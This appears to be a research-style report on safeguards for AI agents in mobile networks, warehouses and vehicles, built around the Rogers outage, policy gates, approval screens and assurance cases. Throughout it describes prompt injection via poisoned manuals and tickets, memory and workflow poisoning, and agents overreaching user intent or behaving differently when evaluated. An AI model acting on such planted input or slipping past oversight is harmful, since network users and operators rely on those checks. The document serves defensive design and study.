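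At 4:43 in the morning, during the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade of the core, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect the outer parts of the network to the core. The filter had limited how many internet routes these routers passed on. Without it, the core routers received more routes than they could process, and the core began to fail within two minutes. The core routers had no limit on how much routing data they would accept, and Xona Partners conclude that such a limit could have prevented the failure. It would have worked whether an engineer, an agent or an attacker had deleted the filter.

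Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk formula lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded. The sixth phase therefore counted as low risk and did not need laboratory testing or senior approval. The five earlier successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if all the phases had been equally risky, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation that gives the 3/*n* rule for larger numbers. The phases also involved different changes, so success in one was little evidence that the next would succeed. An operator could make the same mistake by relaxing checks on an agent's routing changes because the agent had restarted hundreds of components without a problem.

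Engineers could not immediately undo the change because they normally reached the routers through a management network that depended on the core, and they lost access when the core failed. Their phones also used the Rogers network, so the company had to send them SIM cards from other operators. Staff travelled to remote sites to reach the equipment, and identifying the cause took about 14 hours. Xona Partners add that Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, which made it harder to tell which one to reverse. Engineers initially concentrated on the core routers, although the fault was in the distribution routers.

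The outage also kept many phones from automatically switching to another operator's network for emergency calls. Phones can switch when they lose their own network, but Rogers' radio network was still running while its core was down. Service was restored about 26 hours after the first failure.

Rogers has since added overload limits to its core routers, built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. The CRTC (2024), Canada's telecommunications regulator, wrote that these measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

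### A safe change, step by step

The stadium request affects far fewer people than the Rogers upgrade, but the agent's proposal should still go through several checks before it takes full effect. The agent proposes a typed action, `set_slice_share(cells, slice, share, start, end)`, which ordinary software later translates into commands for each manufacturer's equipment. For example, the agent might ask to raise the video slice's share of capacity in 12 cells from 30% to 45% between 18:00 and midnight. An attacker could still influence the values by adding a hospital's cell to the ticket that lists the stadium's cells, so the gate should take the list of cells from the operator's own coverage map.

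The next step is configuration verification. The verifier combines the proposed change with the current settings and calculates how the network would behave, without sending anything to the equipment. It then tests the result against rules, for example that emergency calls keep at least 10% of the capacity in every cell and that every cell can still reach an emergency call centre. It cannot catch problems the rules don't cover. In the Rogers case, a rule about reachability alone might have passed the change, because the routes could have been correct but too numerous for the routers to process. A rule limiting the number of routes could have caught it. Outdated or falsified records of the current settings could also make a dangerous change look safe.

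The operator then tries the change in a digital twin, a simulation it keeps up to date with data from the real network. GSMA Intelligence, the mobile industry association's research arm, recommends testing automation in digital twins before full deployment, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. The twin can simulate tonight's crowd at the stadium, but if an attacker has falsified the traffic measurements, it may show spare capacity that does not exist. A twin can also be too small. The internet has roughly a million routes, so a laboratory network with a thousand might never reproduce the flood of routes that stopped Rogers.

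Before release, the operator also has to check for conflicts with other agents and apps. An energy-saving app may plan to turn off some of the stadium's radio channels at 22:00, when traffic usually falls, just as thousands of people leave the match. Software can easily detect two programs trying to change the same setting, but it needs a model of how the network responds to detect that two different settings affect the same measurement. A third-party app could hide a conflict by failing to declare what it changes, or block a repair by reserving settings it does not need. The operator should compare each app's declaration with the changes it makes, and let urgent repairs override reservations.

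The operator then tries the change on two of the 12 cells. If this trial runs in the afternoon, the stadium may be empty and the operator will learn little about how the change performs in the evening. Rare failures are even harder to notice. Suppose the two cells carry two emergency calls an hour between them, and the change makes 5% of those calls fail. The operator would need to wait for 59 calls, or about 30 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the emergency services agree, the operator can make automated test calls instead of waiting for real emergencies.

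Releasing a change to a few devices first limits the harm only if those devices cannot affect the rest of the network. A faulty change to two cells has mostly local effects, but one to a single distribution router might spread enough bad routes to disrupt the whole core. The operator should measure the size of a release by how much of the network it could affect, and might require a quorum of independent reviewers to approve any change that could affect the core.

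Finally, each device saves its old settings, applies the new ones and restores the old ones unless it receives a confirmation before a timer runs out. NETCONF, a common protocol for configuring network equipment, supports this method, with a default limit of ten minutes. The device can reverse the change by itself, so the method works even if the change has cut off the engineers' access to the device. The confirmation should come from separate monitoring software that has made successful test calls, because a misled agent could confirm its own harmful change.

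An attacker could design a change that causes no harm until after the confirmation, or falsify the measurements so that the monitoring software confirms a bad change. An attacker could also block the confirmation to cancel genuine repairs. Rollback also cannot repair everything a change damages. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback, and Xona Partners consider it unclear whether rollback would have helped with the distribution routers. Restoring the filter might have stopped the flood, but the core routers had already crashed, and Rogers had to limit how quickly phones reconnected to avoid overloading the network again.

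Engineers therefore need a separate way to reach the equipment that does not use the core network, the operator's own mobile service or the usual login system. They should test it regularly by disconnecting the normal route. The agent should have no access to this path, because an attacker who misled the agent could otherwise disable both the network and the means of repairing it.

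## When should a person approve an action, and what must be recorded?

A policy gate can refer a proposed action to a person instead of allowing or refusing it. This helps only if the action can wait for an answer and the person has enough time and information to give a good one.

### How long can the action wait?

A person can approve an action in advance only if

*W* ≥ *t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub>

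where *W* is how long the action can wait without causing harm. The other terms are the time the person takes to notice the request, the time they take to decide, and the time the system needs to carry out the decision.

Emergency braking fails this test. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. In an analysis of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate input, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers need much longer, so a system designed around the average would endanger them.

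Drivers also need time to steady the car. The time budgets suggested in the reviewed studies leave about 6 seconds for this, for a total of about 8.7 seconds. At 20 m/s, the delivery van would travel about 173 m in that time, four times the distance it needs to stop automatically. Even earlier warnings can backfire, because drivers may treat them as false alarms. Real systems may also warn far too late. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

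A warehouse robot can often wait safely by standing still, but reviewing its movements would take too many people. If *N* requests arrive each hour and each takes *d* seconds to review, the company needs *N* × *d* / 3,600 people reviewing continuously. Fifty robots that each start an action every five seconds would make 36,000 requests an hour. At 33 seconds per decision, a typical time in one study of approval screens, the warehouse would need 330 reviewers. Reviewing the mobile operator's agent, with 20 changes an hour, would take one engineer about 11 minutes each hour, or more if the changes are complicated.

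| Action | How long it can wait | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | A fraction of a second | Set limits beforehand |
| A robot's next movement | Seconds | Set limits beforehand and stop the robot |
| A new task or work area for a robot | Seconds to minutes | Approve it before the robot starts, if there are few requests |
| A planned network change | Minutes to hours | Approve it beforehand |
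| An urgent network repair | Minutes | Approve a limited set of repairs in advance |

A stop button does not replace automatic limits. If a worker reacts as quickly as the average driver, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 4 m before the worker presses the button. The button is more useful against harm that builds up slowly, such as a series of unnecessary deliveries.

### How carefully do people review requests?

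Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough scrutiny. Frequent approval requests can have a similar effect, known as approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would also approve almost everything if almost every request were harmless, so this figure does not prove that users are careless.

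Anthropic tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a language model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The participants blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so the human review added almost nothing. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the participants had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code.

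In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include changes to a mobile operator's core network.

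People seem to scrutinize a few substantial decisions more closely than hundreds of small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt more often as they gain experience, with interruptions rising from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening can work for code that a developer can restore, but not for an action that causes harm before anyone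 can react.

An operator should not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the agent should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust.

### What the approver must see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code that file contains.

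An approver may need to know more than the exact effect of one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the approver can detect the problem only by finding out how the agent made the report.

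The team tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
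| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe actions when they had more information, but they took longer to decide. It is less certain that organising the same facts around the consequence helps. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Neither of the last two screens did better than the other when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

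The facts on these screens came from software that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's summary, which may conceal an attack. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated check evaluates an action, so the agent cannot argue for approval. When the company included those explanations and the tools' results, the check did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

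For the stadium change, the mobile operator's approval screen might contain:

| Item | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Original request | Keep video uploads smooth until midnight without affecting emergency calls |
| Exact action | Raise the video slice's share from 30% to 45% in 12 named cells, from 18:00 to midnight |
| Combined consequence | With an earlier change today, emergency calls keep 12% of capacity instead of 20% |
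| Sources | Cells from the coverage map; crowd estimate from an outside ticket, not verified |
| Checks | Configuration verification and digital twin passed; evening trial not yet run |
| Reversal | Devices restore the old settings after ten minutes without confirmation |

The engineer should be able to open the evidence behind each item. A row of green ticks could cause automation bias, so the screen should show what each check covered and which checks have not run. The approval covers only these exact settings. If nobody answers, the gate should block the change.

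### Authority for each type of action

Graded autonomy gives an agent different authority for different types of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Designers sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

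The mobile operator could let its agent read alarms without approval, but require one engineer's approval to restart a component and two engineers' approval to change routing in the core network. The agent must not be able to edit its logs or the gate's rules.

If the agent completes 300 restarts without harm, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate, provided the restarts are independent and typical of future ones. The operator might then let the agent perform restarts without approval, in one cell at a time and outside busy hours, but still require approval for routing changes. The operator should withdraw this extra authority if it suspects an attack, if monitoring stops working, or if the model, prompt or tools change. Software can reduce the agent's authority immediately, but a person should decide whether to restore it.

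Rules written in advance help only if they settle whether an action is allowed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested policies that ordinary users wrote for their agents. Agents took 148 actions that went too far, 133 of which users had approved when asked. Only 26 of the 140 rules allowed or forbade something outright, and the other 114 left the decision for later. A rule that always refused access to private data would have stopped all overreach involving that data without blocking any action the tasks required.

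### Identity, delegation and signatures

An agent's signature on a request identifies the sender, but the operator also needs to know who gave the agent permission. When one agent delegates a task to another, a signed record can name both agents, the permission and its expiry time. An agent cannot pass on more authority than it has received. Suppose an engineer lets the operator's agent change settings in cell 12 until 18:00. That agent may let a supplier's agent read the cell's alarms for ten minutes, but the gate should reject the delegation if it includes cell 13 or lasts until 19:00.

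A valid chain of delegation shows where the authority came from, but it does not show that the engineer wanted this particular action, or that nobody has misled the agent or stolen its key.

As with vehicle messages, a valid signature does not make a claim true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested an agent that had to choose between two software packages. One publisher's description falsely claimed that the competing package was no longer under development. The agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 tests without a signature and in 69 of 72 with a valid one. In half of its replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

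Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has standing, meaning the right to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package but not declare a competitor's package abandoned. Software can check who owns a package without determining whether the claim is true. In one configuration, this check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. It would not catch a publisher that lies about its own product. A mobile operator could apply a similar rule by accepting a supplier's status report on the supplier's own antennas but requiring another source before acting on its claims about a competitor's.

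### Remote attestation and tamper-evident logs

Remote attestation lets an operator check what software a distant device is running. The operator sends the device a new random number. Protected hardware on the device signs that number together with a fingerprint of the software the device loaded, and the operator compares the fingerprint with an approved one. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer.

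Attestation can reveal that someone has replaced a robot's control program, but it does not prove that the approved program is free of flaws or that its sensor data is accurate. If the fingerprint omits the agent's prompt or memory, attestation will not detect a change to either. When a model runs on another company's servers, the operator may be unable to check which version answered a request and may have to rely on the provider's records.

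A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. Each entry includes a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the new event and *H* is a function that produces a short fingerprint of its input. If someone changes an old event, the later fingerprints stop matching. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the operator should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system. Even then, the fingerprints cannot be used to detect events that the software never recorded or entries that were false from the start.

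### Tampering with shared workflows

Agents can save successful methods as reusable workflows and share them with other agents, so an attacker who changes one workflow can affect every agent that uses it. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with three small language models on mathematics, programming and fact-checking. Deleting, adding, changing or reordering steps reduced average accuracy from about 62% to 16.83%.

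The defence uses trajectories, which are records of what agents did on earlier tasks. Each agent signs its trajectory before uploading it. An agent that later downloads a workflow also receives several trajectories, checks their signatures, and has a language model compare each step of the workflow with them. If the workflow branches, the agent downloads only the records for the branch it takes.

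The defence detected 79.97% of tampered workflows and wrongly rejected 8% to 23% of valid ones, depending on the task. If one workflow in 100 were tampered with, then among 10,000 workflows the defence would catch about 80 of the 100 bad ones but also flag about 1,450 good ones, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false.

These errors arise because a signature protects the trajectories while a language model still judges whether the workflow matches them. The method also assumes that most contributing agents are honest and that their keys are safe. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who gradually adapts to the defence.

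A simpler option for an operator that writes its own repair procedures is to have an engineer review each finished workflow and sign it with a key stored outside the repository. Agents would then detect any later change to the text without using a model. Trajectories are more useful when many organisations contribute and no one can vouch for the finished workflow.

### Signed memory

An agent's memory needs similar protection. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a server uses a secret key to attach a code to each new memory entry, and the agent ignores entries without a valid code. In simulated questions about company policy, this reduced the success rate of false entries without a valid code from 93–100% to zero.

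Signing alone did not stop a legitimate user who planted false information through the agent's normal interface, because the server signed those entries too. Sharma therefore added random sampling. The agent retrieves 20 relevant entries, draws five at random and answers the question. It does this five times. A language model then classifies the answers, and the system takes the majority verdict.

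If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. Even if the agent always believes the false entry, the chance that it affects at least three of the five answers is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The measured attack success rate was 8.0%, just below this limit. But attacks succeeded 92.7% of the time with three false entries in a store of 13. The protection therefore depends on limiting how many entries one person can add on a subject. The protection also reduced correct answers to ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

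The code covers the session and time of each entry as well as its text. If the delivery company discovers that a driver has been planting false notes, it can find and remove the other entries from the same sessions.

### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose the network agent restarts the wrong component and calls fail across a district. An investigator needs to establish what the agent read, what it proposed, who or what allowed the action, and what the equipment then did. Al-Refai and colleagues list traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs, versioned policies, records of memory updates, ways for people to override the agent, and clear responsibilities. For this outage, the operator would need to keep:

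| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt, tool and policy versions | Which system made and checked the proposal? |
| Inputs, memory entries and their sources | What could have misled the agent? |
| Every proposal, including refused ones | Did the agent keep trying after a refusal? |
| Identities and delegation records | Whose authority did it use? |
| Results of each check | Why did the gate allow the restart? |
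| The approval screen and the time spent on it | What could the engineer have noticed? |
| Command sent and state before and after | What did the equipment do? |
| Alarms, overrides and recovery steps | When could someone have limited the harm? |

The operator has to save the agent's original outputs, because an investigator cannot rely on running the agent again. The model may give a different answer, or the provider may have withdrawn it. The operator also needs accurate clocks on every system and a copy of the logs that engineers can reach during an outage. These logs may contain passwords and customer data, so the operator should remove secrets and restrict access.

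Missing records make it harder to connect separate actions. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a monitor with complete records detected 86.2% of violations that developed over several steps. It detected 63.8% when some records were missing, and 60.0% without links between files and the data used to make them. In the network outage, the investigator could follow such links from the restart to a false log entry, and from there to every other change that relied on that entry.

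## What evidence would justify deployment, and which practices carry over between sectors?

Good records help an investigator explain an outage. Before the agent goes into service, the operator needs grounds for believing that the outage will not happen. An assurance case sets out those grounds as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It has five parts:

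- The claim states what must hold.
- The evidence consists of tests, proofs, reviews and operating records.
- The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.
- The assumptions are whatever the argument takes for granted.
- The defeaters are doubts that would break the case if they turned out to be true.

A defeater may concern the claim, the evidence or the argument that connects them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and concludes that agents mainly weaken the argument. Established tests assume that engineers can specify how a system may behave, that it stays the same after testing, that its parts behave predictably together, and that people can supervise it. These assumptions are all less likely to hold for an agent that picks its own sources and stores memories.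 A company may therefore have a clear claim and genuine test results but no good reason to think the results apply to the system in use.

Richard and colleagues studied military systems, but a mobile operator's testers rely on the same assumptions. The review found that documented methods do not support broad claims about a whole agent system. Mature methods could support narrower claims, such as that software enforces a particular limit while the agent runs. A claim must also state what it covers, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists as the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain, the agent's authority and the acceptable risk.

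### A short case for the network agent

Suppose the mobile operator wants to claim that no single poisoned input can make its network agent cause a wide outage. A poisoned input is one item the agent reads whose content an attacker fully controls, such as a complaint or a page in a manual. A wide outage is a loss of service in more than 50 cells at once. The claim applies only to changes the agent makes to the radio network, and only to one combination of model, prompt, tools and gate rules.

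The argument begins by assuming that the attack on the model succeeds, so the agent proposes whatever the attacker wants. Four supporting claims then have to prevent the outage:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change the network only through the policy gate | Review of every credential and connection; attempts to reach equipment directly | A forgotten maintenance account |
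| The gate reads approvals and cell lists only from records that the attacker cannot edit | Code review; tests with false values in everything the agent reads | The coverage map imports data from tickets |
| Each change affects at most 12 cells and no core or distribution router | Proof of the gate's rule | Several changes add up |
| Devices restore their old settings unless separate monitoring confirms the new ones | Drills that cut the connection during a change | The harm starts after the confirmation |

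These four claims can all be true while the main claim is false. Suppose an attacker has altered a page in a manual that the agent consults for every repair. The page now recommends a setting that works in light traffic but drops calls in heavy traffic. One morning, the agent applies the setting to 240 cells over an hour, in 20 changes of 12 cells each, and the monitoring software's test calls succeed after every change. When traffic becomes heavy that evening, all 240 cells drop calls.

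The operator can close this gap by limiting how many cells have agent-made changes that have not yet been through a busy evening. If the gate set the limit at 48 cells, for example, the agent could make only four 12-cell changes a day without an engineer's approval, instead of 20 an hour.

The weakest part of the case is now its assumption that changes to 48 cells do not harm many others. Phones that lose one cell try its neighbours and may overload them, and a flood of reconnecting phones can strain the core. Simulations support the assumption only for the combinations engineers thought to simulate. The operator can rely less on the assumption by adding overload limits to the core, as Rogers did after its outage, and to neighbouring cells.

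The word "single" also excludes an attacker who has compromised a supplier's agent, because that attacker can send many messages and falsify measurements at the same time. The operator needs a separate case for that attacker.

Gaps often occur where two components meet. Zheng and colleagues recommend a contract for each interface that states the assumptions about a component's inputs and the conditions its outputs should satisfy. The contract for the monitoring software might require measurements less than a minute old and a status of "unknown" when it cannot reach a cell. The rollback timer would then treat "unknown" as no confirmation.

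### Why attack tests and random tests support a case differently

If the agent handled 300 ordinary repair tickets without making a harmful change, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below about 1%, provided the tickets were a random sample of its future work.

Three hundred failed attacks do not support such a figure, because testers cannot randomly sample attacks that have yet to be invented. The claim about poisoned inputs also covers every possible input, so failed attacks cannot prove it, though a single successful attack would refute it. How much support the failed attacks add depends on how hard the testers tried, what they knew about the defences, and whether they could revise their attacks.

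Pan and colleagues treat adversarial inputs as a form of accelerated testing, in which engineers stress a product to make it fail sooner. An engineer who runs a battery at high temperature can use the relation between temperature and ageing to estimate how long it would last at room temperature. Attack tests can reveal how an agent fails, but no comparable relation lets engineers estimate its failure rate in ordinary work from the attack success rate.

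The case already assumes a misled agent, so the most useful attack test leaves the model out. Testers send proposals directly to the gate, including ones that no model has yet produced. The results then do not depend on how the model behaves during the test, which matters because agents may act differently under evaluation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, describes this risk.

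The operator cannot test every proposal, because a network of 5,000 cells offers about 5 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 12 of them. But the gate's rule only counts the cells in a proposal, so a short proof can cover every possible proposal. The operator still needs simulations to check that the limit of 12 is low enough, and ordinary tickets to find out how many useful repairs the gate wrongly refuses, because the proof establishes neither.

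Several pieces of evidence may share a weakness. If a code review and an attempted break-in both start from the same list of network connections, both will miss any connection not on the list. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) goes further by not transferring evidence between deployments. Under that rule, 10,000 successful changes to a city network would not count towards the case for deployment on a rural network with different equipment.

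The operator should also set thresholds for how the agent works. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that release decisions consider both the agent's results and process measures, such as how often it violates constraints and how complete its records are. If the records of 60 of the 300 tickets are missing, the operator can check only 240, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 1.25%. Even that bound may be too low, because records may be missing precisely where something went wrong.

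### What should reopen the case

Traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes at a pace that people can manage. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that agents challenge all three assumptions, so a case should also record the events that would invalidate it. For the network agent, these might include:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What the operator should do |
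|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | How well the agent repairs faults and how often it proposes harm | Repeat the ticket tests |
| New tool or credential | That the gate is the only route to the network | Repeat the access review before connecting it |
| New type of attack | What an attacker can reach or do | Look for supporting claims that assume the attack is impossible |
| New network equipment or software | How far changes spread and whether rollback works | Repeat the simulations and drills |
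| A change affects cells that the simulation had not predicted | The assumption about neighbouring cells | Suspend that type of change and investigate |

Replacing the model does not invalidate the proof of the gate's rule, provided the gate and the action format stay the same, because the argument already assumes that the model is misled. Adding a tool can weaken the case for deployment more, even if the agent rarely uses it, because the tool may offer a way around the gate.

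A new attack on another company's product may also give an operator reason to reopen its case for deployment. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without any action by the user. If an operator's case assumed that a message was harmless until someone opened it, the operator should have reopened the case when the flaw became public. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes but do not calculate failure rates from them.

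Evidence can also go out of date without any obvious event, for example as traffic patterns change. Richard and colleagues propose that every remaining uncertainty have an owner and a condition under which it is no longer accepted. The head of radio planning might own the assumption about neighbouring cells and have to renew it every six months. If nobody renews it, the gate should require an engineer's approval for changes that depend on it.

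### How the three sectors differ

The same kind of case could support the fleet agent or the warehouse agent, but its supporting claims would be different.

| | Connected vehicles | Robots | Telecommunications networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Fractions of a second for braking; hours or days for updates | Seconds for a new task; much less near people | Minutes or hours for most changes |
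| Can anyone undo the action? | A route or update, often; a collision, no | A movement, often; an injury or dropped load, no | A setting, if access survives; a missed emergency call, no |
| Safe fallback state | Usually a controlled stop in a safe place | Usually a stop for wheeled robots; a two-legged robot may have to kneel | Last working settings, with emergency calls still available |
| What an attacker can reach | Signs, radio messages, speech, supplier accounts | Labels, speech, wireless links, other robots' reports | Complaints, tickets, logs, outside apps, suppliers' agents |
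| Who approves the product | A public authority in the EU; carmakers certify their own vehicles in the US | Usually the manufacturer; an independent body for some safety components | Usually equipment makers certify their products; the operator approves its own agent |
| How updates gain approval | Carmaker's controlled process; the authority reviews changes to approved features | Manufacturer or installer reassesses the risk | Operator's change process, usually without outside approval |

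The sectors differ most in their fallback states. A van or wheeled robot can often stop, causing a late delivery or a blocked aisle, but a network that stops also cuts off emergency calls.

A simple calculation explains why this changes the rule for using the fallback. Let *p* be the chance that the current action is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous action continues, and *C* the harm from an unnecessary stop. If stopping prevents the whole of *H*, the system should stop when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives

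*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a collision between a robot and a worker would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The robot should then stop if the chance of a collision is above about 0.1%. If needlessly shutting down part of a network would do half as much harm as the fault the operator fears, the operator should shut it down only when the chance of that fault is above 33%.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This works for a network agent while the network is healthy, because the network keeps running on its existing settings. During an outage, those settings may be the cause, and waiting for an engineer prolongs the outage. The operator then needs a small set of repairs that engineers approved in advance, and the assurance case has to cover those repairs as well as the decision to do nothing.

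### Which practices carry over

Practices concerning who has authority to act carry over best between sectors, while those that depend on physics, timing or the consequences of stopping need more work to transfer.

| Practice | Does it carry over? | What changes between sectors |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes and separate software decides | Yes, unchanged | Only the rules that the software enforces |
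| Least privilege and approvals for one exact action | Yes, unchanged | Only the names of the actions |
| Provenance and tamper-evident logs | Yes, unchanged | Only the events to record |
| Attack tests that adapt to the defences | Yes, unchanged | Only the attacker's routes and goals |
| Gradual release | With adaptation | Count vans or robots, but measure how much of a network a change could affect |
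| Human approval | With adaptation | Possible for updates and network changes, too slow for braking |
| Runtime assurance | With adaptation | Vehicles and robots need a proven manoeuvre; networks need configuration checks and timed rollback |
| Simulation before action | With adaptation | Each sector needs its own model of how harm spreads |
| "Stop when in doubt" | No | Stopping a network can cause the harm it is meant to prevent |
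| Numerical limits and measured failure rates | No | Each deployment needs its own |
| Product approvals | No | Approval of a vehicle is not evidence about a robot or a network |

Even a practice that carries over unchanged needs knowledge of each sector. A gate can use the same software to check approvals for van updates and routing changes, but only a network engineer can decide how many routes a core router can accept.

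Runtime assurance is the hardest practice to adapt to telecommunications networks. An engineer can calculate how far a van travels before it stops, but a network has thousands of interacting devices and no single action that makes it safe. Configuration checks and timed rollback serve a similar purpose, but they do not prove that a verified controller can always take over.

Telecommunications practices can also help the other two sectors. The delivery company could require a van to return to its previous software unless separate tests confirm the update, just as a network device returns to its old settings unless a change is confirmed. The van would have to stay parked until those tests finished, because restoring the old braking software during a drive could be more dangerous than the original fault.

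### Is trustworthiness one problem?

Al-Refai and colleagues argue that the trustworthiness of agents is one problem that takes different forms across sectors. They compare power systems, high-performance computing, communication networks, and a combined group of vehicles, robots and drones. In every sector, a model's interpretation at some point becomes an action with consequences. For robots, this happens between the planner and the motors, and for networks, between a person's intent and the configuration.

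Al-Refai and colleagues found that engineers in all four fields respond by having a separate component carry out actions, dividing work among specialised agents, adding ways to recover from errors, and limiting the agent's autonomy. They regard the fact that four unrelated communities all limit autonomy as their strongest evidence that unrestricted agents are not yet viable in critical infrastructure. The shared pattern also fits the claim that trustworthiness is one problem. But these communities draw on many of the same models and much of the same agent research, so their agreement supports that claim less than four independent discoveries would. The survey also can't show how vehicles and robots differ, because it groups them together.

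Its own ratings suggest that work on machines is stronger on safety than work on networks. It rates four of its works on vehicles, robots and drones as strong on safety, and three of these describe ways to override an unsafe planner. None of its seven works specifically about communication networks receives that rating. The ratings are qualitative, but they are consistent with the difficulty of finding a verified fallback for a whole network.

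Al-Refai and colleagues also write that a system earns trust by detecting and correcting errors before the consequences spread. That works for a network setting that reverts after ten minutes, but correction comes too late once a robot has struck a worker, so the case for deploying a robot has to depend more on prevention.

The survey is inconsistent about audit records. It states in one place that vehicle regulations already require the end-to-end traceability that agents need, while the other sectors have no equivalent, but elsewhere that those regulations do not specify how to reconstruct the chain from perception to action. The EU's machinery rules will also require some logs for robots from January 2027, so the gap between vehicles and robots is smaller than the first statement suggests.

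Practices that limit an agent's authority carry over best between sectors. A false invoice, a misleading road sign and a poisoned fault log all exploit a model's inability to reliably separate instructions from data, and a gate outside the model that restricts its actions limits the damage from each. Practices for responding when something goes wrong carry over less well, because a van, a two-legged robot and a mobile network need different fallback states.

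Al-Refai and colleagues want graded assurance levels that would let engineers compare evidence across sectors, as aviation and carmaking each have for their own field. They acknowledge that validation results for agents currently have no common unit of evidence. A common scale would also have to compare different kinds of harm. A faulty van might injure two people, while a faulty network might leave a million people without service for an hour and delay a few emergency calls. Tests cannot determine whether these failures belong at the same level, because that depends on how society weighs the harms.

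### Rules and guidance that span the sectors

Two EU laws impose duties on companies in more than one of these sectors. Most of the material written specifically for agents is advisory.

| Rule or guidance | Force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | In force; duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others start on 11 December 2027 |
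| NIST's security overlays for agents | Advisory for private companies | Proposed |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Advisory | Under way since February 2026 |
| Joint guidance from six cyber agencies | Advisory | Published in May 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Advisory | Published |

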